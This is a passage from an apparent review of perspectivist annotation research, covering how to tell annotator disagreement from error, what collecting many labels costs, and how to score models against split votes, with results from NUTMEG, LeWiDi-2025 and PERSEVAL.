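Researchers with only one round of labels and no written reasons can still look at who agrees with whom. In the opening example, a single post reveals little, but the same five people would keep voting together over hundreds of posts. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses this idea in a statistical model that requires each annotator's group, such as their age group or gender. The model assumes that each group has one true label for each item, and that members always give this label when they are trying. It attributes any other label to what the paper calls "spam", which includes honest mistakes. The model estimates each group's true labels and each annotator's reliability together, so labels from someone who often contradicts their own group count for less.

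Ivey and colleagues first tested the model on 150 simulated annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority. It recovered most of both groups' labels, while methods that assume one right answer got more of the minority's labels wrong as the groups diverged. Its reliability estimates correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for an older model, MACE. Small groups need many more labels, however. Five labels per item were enough to recover the opinions of a group making up 30% of the annotators with 92% accuracy, but a group of 10% would have needed more than 15. As in Basile's simulation, the simulated annotators behaved exactly as the method assumes.

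Results on real data were mixed. Ivey and colleagues grouped annotators by gender, age, race or education, and trained classifiers to predict how each group would label new texts. Cleaning the labels with NUTMEG improved predictions of politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness. They suggest that people disagreed about offensiveness for reasons unrelated to these groups, such as whether an encouraging remark with a swear word in it was offensive. NUTMEG is likely to treat sincere individual views of this kind as noise. Conversely, if a whole group misread the guidelines, NUTMEG would preserve the mistake as that group's opinion.

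Basile has evidence that demographics can be the wrong way to group annotators. In *Hierarchical Clustering of Label-based Annotator Representations for Mining Perspectives* (2023), Lo and Basile grouped annotators by their labels alone. They used EPIC, a collection of 3,000 short online exchanges in which 74 people from Australia, Britain, India, Ireland and the United States had marked replies as ironic or not. One method grouped people by how often each pair agreed, and the other compressed each person's full record of labels and grouped similar records. Lo and Basile then compared the resulting groups with the annotators' gender, nationality and generation, using two indices on which 0 means a match no better than chance and 1 means a perfect match.

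| Grouping method | Compared with | Adjusted Rand index | Adjusted mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between pairs | Gender | 0.030 | 0.032 |
| Agreement between pairs | Nationality | −0.007 | −0.007 |
| Agreement between pairs | Generation | −0.002 | −0.009 |
| Compressed records | Gender | −0.001 | 0.007 |
| Compressed records | Nationality | 0.104 | 0.195 |
| Compressed records | Generation | −0.004 | 0.052 |

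The groups barely matched the annotators' demographics, apart from a weak link with nationality under one method. Lo and Basile suggest that other parts of people's backgrounds may shape what they find ironic. That is plausible, but the data were also very sparse. Each annotator labelled about 200 of the 3,000 exchanges, so an average pair had only about ten in common. Lo and Basile set agreement to zero for 82 pairs with none in common, and to one for 158 pairs who agreed completely on too few exchanges to calculate a score. Real cultural differences could easily go undetected in data this sparse. Even the link with nationality is uncertain, because the compressed records also reflected which exchanges each person had seen.

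It is also unclear whether the groups represent opinions. Under the pairwise method, one group marked 17% of its exchanges as ironic and another marked 45%. This could reflect different ideas of irony, or some people clicking "not ironic" by default. Lo and Basile leave it to future work to check whether an annotator's group is related to the quality of their annotations.

They did find that combining classifiers trained on the separate groups worked better than using a single classifier trained on majority labels. The average F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.619 for the combination and 0.585 for the single classifier. But they did not compare this with classifiers trained on random groups, so part of the gain may come from combining several models. *Voices in a Crowd* (Vitsakis, Parekh and Konstas, 2024) also groups annotators by behaviour, then checks the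 groups with statistical measures and a qualitative analysis. Examining what a group's members have in common seems essential, because a cluster of careless annotators can look as coherent as a cluster of people with a shared view.

### When can researchers separate them?

In their AAAI paper, Basile and colleagues left open when, if ever, subjectivity and error can be separated. Later work answers this fairly well for random slips. Researchers can estimate how common slips are by asking people to label items again, and can find many individual slips by asking for reasons. These methods help much less with lasting misreadings. Like an opinion, a misreading can be stable over time, predictable from the person's other labels and shared by a whole group, so no analysis of the labels alone can reliably tell the two apart.

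Written reasons can help distinguish errors from opinions if someone checks them against the guidelines. An annotator who writes "no slurs, so not hateful" reveals a misreading that the label alone would not show. But this only works where the guidelines settle the question. When researchers deliberately leave "hateful" to the annotators' judgement, there may be no rule to check the reason against, so error is hardest to define on the tasks where perspectivism matters most. Xu and colleagues, who want preference data to preserve disagreement, accept that separating it from error remains difficult even with written reasons.

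All of these methods need the separate labels that Basile wants every dataset to include, but most also need information those labels do not contain, such as a second round of answers, written reasons or details about the annotators. Researchers have to plan for this when they collect the data, because it is usually too late to ask the annotators afterwards.

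## What does keeping every label cost, and how can a model be scored without one right answer?

In their 2021 preprint, Basile and colleagues concede three shortcomings, and the AAAI version repeats them. Researchers need several annotators per item, which can be too slow or expensive in medicine or for very large datasets. Most standard methods are designed for one label per item. A model is also harder to validate when there is no single answer to check it against.

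Publishing every label, as Basile asks researchers to do, adds little expense. A team that took a majority vote of five labels has already paid for all five, and releasing them adds a few columns to a file. Publishing the annotators' age, ethnicity or politics needs more care. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, warn that collecting such details can intrude on people's privacy.

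### More items or more annotators?

The main cost is collecting extra labels. A budget of 10,000 labels covers 10,000 items once, 3,333 items three times or 833 items twelve times.

*PERSEVAL* (Lo, Casola and colleagues, 2025) compares five datasets, which differ widely in how many labels they collect per item. DICES, a dataset on chatbot safety, contains 43,050 labels but only 350 conversations, because 123 people rated every one. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus has about 3.4 labels per text. At that rate, the DICES labels would have covered roughly 12,600 conversations. That would give a model far more kinds of conversation to learn from, but much less information about how people disagree on each one.

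For yes/no tasks, Basile and colleagues suggest at least 12 annotators per item, so that a statistically significant majority can emerge. With 12 annotators, a two-sided test at the 5% level requires a split of at least 10–2. If all 12 answered by coin toss, they would reach that threshold about 4% of the time, but would split 9–3 or more unevenly about 15% of the time. Three annotators can never pass the test, because they would all agree by chance a quarter of the time. Six would pass if unanimous, so the main benefit of having 12 is that two can dissent.

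This advice helps researchers find a majority but does much less for minorities. If 60% of people consider a post hateful, twelve random annotators will split 10–2 or more lopsidedly only about 9% of the time. The "qualified majority" method, which discards items without a significant majority, would therefore discard most of the posts on which people are really divided. There is also a 28% chance that none of the twelve annotators belongs to a group that makes up 10% of the population.

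Basile and colleagues also recommend recruiting annotators with varied origins, cultures and skills, which addresses this problem more directly. A team comparing two communities can recruit six people from each.

### Choosing which labels to buy

Some items need more labels than others. In active learning, a program trains a model on the labels collected so far, picks the unlabelled items that seem most useful, sends them to an annotator and repeats until the money runs out. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* that the usual procedure assumes that each item has one true label, that the annotator always supplies it and, often, that every label costs the same.

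These assumptions can waste money when people disagree. Many programs buy labels for the items with the highest entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty. For two labels, entropy runs from 0, when the model gives one label a 100% chance, to 0.69, when it gives each a 50% chance. If people split 60/40 over a joke and the model predicts exactly that, its entropy is 0.67. The program will keep buying labels for similar jokes, although the model already predicts the split correctly. Gruber and colleagues describe a remedy that Baumler and colleagues proposed in 2023. The method trains a separate model to predict how much annotators will disagree, then buys labels where this prediction differs most from the main model's uncertainty.

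Researchers also have to decide whom to ask. Gruber and colleagues discuss one method that looks for the most informative combination of item and annotator, and another that picks annotators to keep a range of views. Both treat all variation as genuine, so they could spend part of the budget on careless annotators whose odd labels look informative. Gruber and colleagues give no rule for how many items to give up for each extra annotator, and say several of the adaptations they discuss still need testing.

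Some methods cost less than hiring extra annotators. Frenda and colleagues mention a 2019 method that groups similar texts and pools their labels, so each text needs fewer of its own. This should work if similar texts divide people in similar ways, which seems doubtful for jokes, where one word can change the reaction. Language models can also supply labels, or a whole distribution of them, at little cost. But Xu and Jurgens warn that these labels compress human disagreement, and that telling a model to adopt a persona captures only a small part of the variation between people. A team that relies on such labels could easily miss much of the disagreement it wanted to record.

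### Scoring a prediction against a split vote

Researchers in machine translation have long accepted that a sentence has many good translations, and they can use their standard scores to compare a program's output with several human translations. In *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021) argue that classification needs similar treatment. They describe two ways to do this. One compares the model's probabilities with the distribution of labels, and the other compares separate predictions for each annotator with that annotator's own labels.

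A common measure for comparing distributions is cross-entropy:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(k) ln q(k)

p(k) is the share of annotators who chose label k, q(k) is the probability the model assigned to k, and the sum runs over all the labels. A lower score is better.

The formula also suggests that perspectivism fits standard methods better than Basile and colleagues feared. Most neural classifiers already train by minimising cross-entropy, which can take a distribution as its target instead of a single label. Copying an item once per label has the same effect. If a joke appears three times as "hateful" and twice as "not hateful", the average cross-entropy over the five copies equals the cross-entropy against a 60/40 soft label. The 2021 preprint calls copying weak perspectivism and this form of soft-loss learning strong perspectivism, but both give the model the same objective when every item has the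 same number of labels.

Suppose ten annotators split 6–4 over a post. One model gives the majority label a probability of 95%, and another gives it 60%. Both models favor the majority label, so an ordinary accuracy test scores them equally. Measured against the annotators' split, the first model has a cross-entropy of 1.23 and the second has a clearly better 0.67 (lower is better).

But if three of the four dissenters pressed the wrong key, the valid split is 9–1. The confident model then scores better, with a cross-entropy of 0.35 against 0.55. The table also gives the Manhattan distance, which adds up the gaps between the predicted and actual shares.

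| Valid split | Cross-entropy, 95/5 model | Cross-entropy, 60/40 model | Manhattan distance, 95/5 model | Manhattan distance, 60/40 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–4 (no slips) | 1.23 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| 8–2 (two slips) | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 9–1 (three slips) | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Noise in the test labels can therefore decide which model wins, and changing the measure does not remove the problem. With two slips, the winner even depends on the measure, because cross-entropy penalises a confident model heavily for every dissenting label. This example is only one post, and random slips partly cancel out over thousands of posts. But slips that mostly push lopsided votes towards an even split will consistently favour the less confident model.

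Basile and colleagues are inconsistent about how to treat annotation noise and items on which annotators largely agree. The evaluation paper rejects "the notion that we should remove annotation noise from datasets", although Basile's first proposition covers only diverging opinions. The paper also opposes testing only on high-agreement items, because this hides how hard the task is. But the AAAI paper lists testing on items with "overwhelming majorities" among the existing ways to evaluate perspectivist models. Its call for new measures that account for chance and label noise is more realistic.

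### Correcting for slips

Gordon and colleagues had already proposed a correction, disagreement deconvolution, in 2021. As Frenda and colleagues describe it, the method estimates how likely a label is to differ from an annotator's most common response. It uses this probability to adjust each item's label distribution, then builds a new test set with many answers per item.

In a simplified version with two labels, let s be the share of annotators whose settled answer is "hateful", and f the chance that any label is a slip. The observed share is then o = s(1 − f) + (1 − s)f, so s = (o − f) / (1 − 2f). In the repeated-labelling study by Abercrombie and colleagues, people gave the same label for offensive language 74.4% of the time. If all their changes were random slips, f would be about 0.15. An observed share of 60% would then mean a settled share of 64%, and an observed 85% would mean 100%.

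On the Jigsaw dataset, Gordon and colleagues found that the usual measures can overstate a classifier's performance. If people really divide 64/36 over a comment, any single answer contradicts at least 36% of them, yet scoring against the majority vote counts the majority answer as entirely correct.

However, the correction works only on average. It cannot show that three particular dissenters mislabelled one post by accident and, like relabelling, it cannot catch misreadings that an annotator would repeat.

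### Predicting individual annotators

Basile trained a separate classifier for each annotator in the 2020 simulation, but this is hard with real datasets because each person labels few examples. The irony dataset MultiPICo has 94,342 labels from 506 people, or about 186 each, and the sarcasm dataset CSC has only about 37 per person. Newer methods instead train one model on everyone's labels and give it information about each annotator.

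The Learning with Disagreements competitions have become the main place to compare such methods. The first, in 2021, included humour, part-of-speech tagging and object recognition, and scored entries by F1 and cross-entropy. Models that accounted for noise and disagreement nearly always had the best cross-entropy. The second, in 2023, focused on subjective tasks such as detecting misogyny and hate speech, and 30 groups submitted predictions.

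Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report on the third edition, which Basile helped organise. Fifteen teams took part. They could predict each item's distribution of labels, each annotator's label, or both. The organisers dropped cross-entropy because earlier work had found that it behaves counterintuitively. For instance, a perfect prediction of a 60/40 split scores 0.67, not 0. They instead used the Manhattan distance for categories and, for rating scales, the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the ratings are.

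The results for individual annotators varied greatly by dataset. In the table, 0 is a perfect score. For irony and entailment, the figures are error rates, and for the two rating scales they are the average distance from the annotator's rating, as a share of the scale.

| Task | Annotators | Best system | Always predicting the most frequent label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 506 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
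| Sarcasm | 872 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Entailment | 4 | 0.124 | 0.345 |
| Paraphrase | 4 | 0.080 | 0.362 |

On irony, the best system's error rate was less than three points below that of a program that ignored both the text and the annotator. Systems did far better on the two datasets where the same four people labelled every item, which gave each system hundreds of examples per person. The leading systems on those two datasets also used the annotators' written explanations of their labels, which few datasets contain.

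The overall winner, Opt-ICL, was a language model that received as many of an annotator's earlier labels as would fit in the prompt. These examples produced large gains, while demographic details made almost no difference. The runner-up, described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), predicted each annotator's label from a handful of examples, then combined the predictions into a soft label. The top three systems overall all built their soft labels this way, which is good evidence that modelling individuals can help predict the group. But it isn't always necessary, since a system with no explicit information about annotators tied for first place on soft labels for irony.

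That contest also shows how the cost of labels limits how well systems can be scored. The best Manhattan distance on irony was 0.422, which means the predicted share of "ironic" labels was off by about 21 percentage points on average. But each item had only about five labels. If 70% of all possible annotators would call a reply ironic, the share among five random annotators would differ from that figure by 17 points on average, and the share among twelve would differ by 11. For a system that doesn't use the annotators' identities, much of the apparent error could come from the small sample of labels.

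### Scoring models on new people

Every annotator in the 2025 test sets had also labelled training data. Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves open how well the models would work for people who had never labelled anything, who would make up most of a real product's users.

PERSEVAL, which Basile co-wrote, tests how well a model predicts individual people's labels. Lo and colleagues separate the annotators who supply the training labels from the "users" on whom they test the model. Each test case pairs a text with one user. The model may receive the user's demographic traits, a few of that user's earlier labels, both or neither. Lo and colleagues report F1 for all the labels together, then average it by user, by text and by demographic group, so that readers can see when a model with a good overall score does poorly for one group.

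They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on each dataset and also tested two models that they only prompted, including a small version of Llama. The table shows overall F1 when both the users and the texts were new to RoBERTa. "Traits" means demographic traits or, for the Brexit tweets, whether the user belonged to the group that the abuse targets.

| Dataset | RoBERTa, text only | RoBERTa, with traits | Llama, text only | Llama, with traits | Llama, with five of the user's labels |
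|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC (irony) | 0.555 | 0.542 | 0.529 | 0.484 | 0.546 |
| Brexit tweets (abuse) | 0.567 | 0.558 | 0.502 | 0.527 | 0.330 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.688 | 0.691 | 0.593 | 0.515 | 0.626 |
| MD-Agreement (offence) | 0.665 | No traits available | 0.556 | No traits available | 0.613 |
| DICES (chatbot safety) | 0.340 | 0.400 | 0.290 | 0.298 | 0.355 |

Traits clearly helped RoBERTa only on DICES. Lo and colleagues write that demographics consistently help the prompted models, but Llama's scores fell on irony and hate speech when the prompt described the user. Five of the user's own labels helped more, except on the Brexit tweets, which only six people had labelled. Both models are small and dated, so stronger ones might use the same information better.

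Lo and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on other people's labels for the test texts. On all four datasets with traits, this raised the text-only score by more than adding traits had. On DICES, for example, the score rose from 0.340 to 0.440. Part of the gain may come from having more training data, but other people's reactions to a text still seem to predict a stranger's reaction better than the stranger's age or gender does.

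PERSEVAL is still affected by slips, because it counts each user's label as the right answer for that user. Lo and colleagues also say that it doesn't cover tasks with a single correct answer. It therefore can't be used to score a perspectivist model for medical diagnosis.

### What has changed since the 2024 survey

Frenda and colleagues found that evaluation and explainability were the least studied areas of perspectivist research. The 2025 competition and PERSEVAL have since advanced evaluation a good deal, but researchers still have no agreed standard for a fair result. Xu and Jurgens say that most studies report gaps between groups without saying which would be unacceptable. If a model predicts older users' judgements less accurately than younger users', PERSEVAL can measure the difference, but people still have to decide whether it matters.

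Work on explainability has moved more slowly. The survey described one pilot study, which compared classifiers trained on different perspectives to see which sentence structures led them to classify hate speech differently. *Perspectives in Play* (2025) trained models on soft labels for hate speech, abuse, irony and stance detection. These models matched the distribution of human labels more closely than models trained on majority labels, and had higher F1 scores. Their predictions were less confident for irony and stance, which may be appropriate where people are divided. The study then used attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of a text contributed to a prediction.

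Attribution can show that a word made a "hateful" prediction more likely, but not why one annotator objected to the word and another did not. According to Xu and Jurgens, most explanation methods have this limitation because they were designed for single-label predictions. Xu and Jurgens describe a 2025 proposal, Behavior Alignment Explainability, that checks whether a model's explanations match the patterns of agreement among real annotators.
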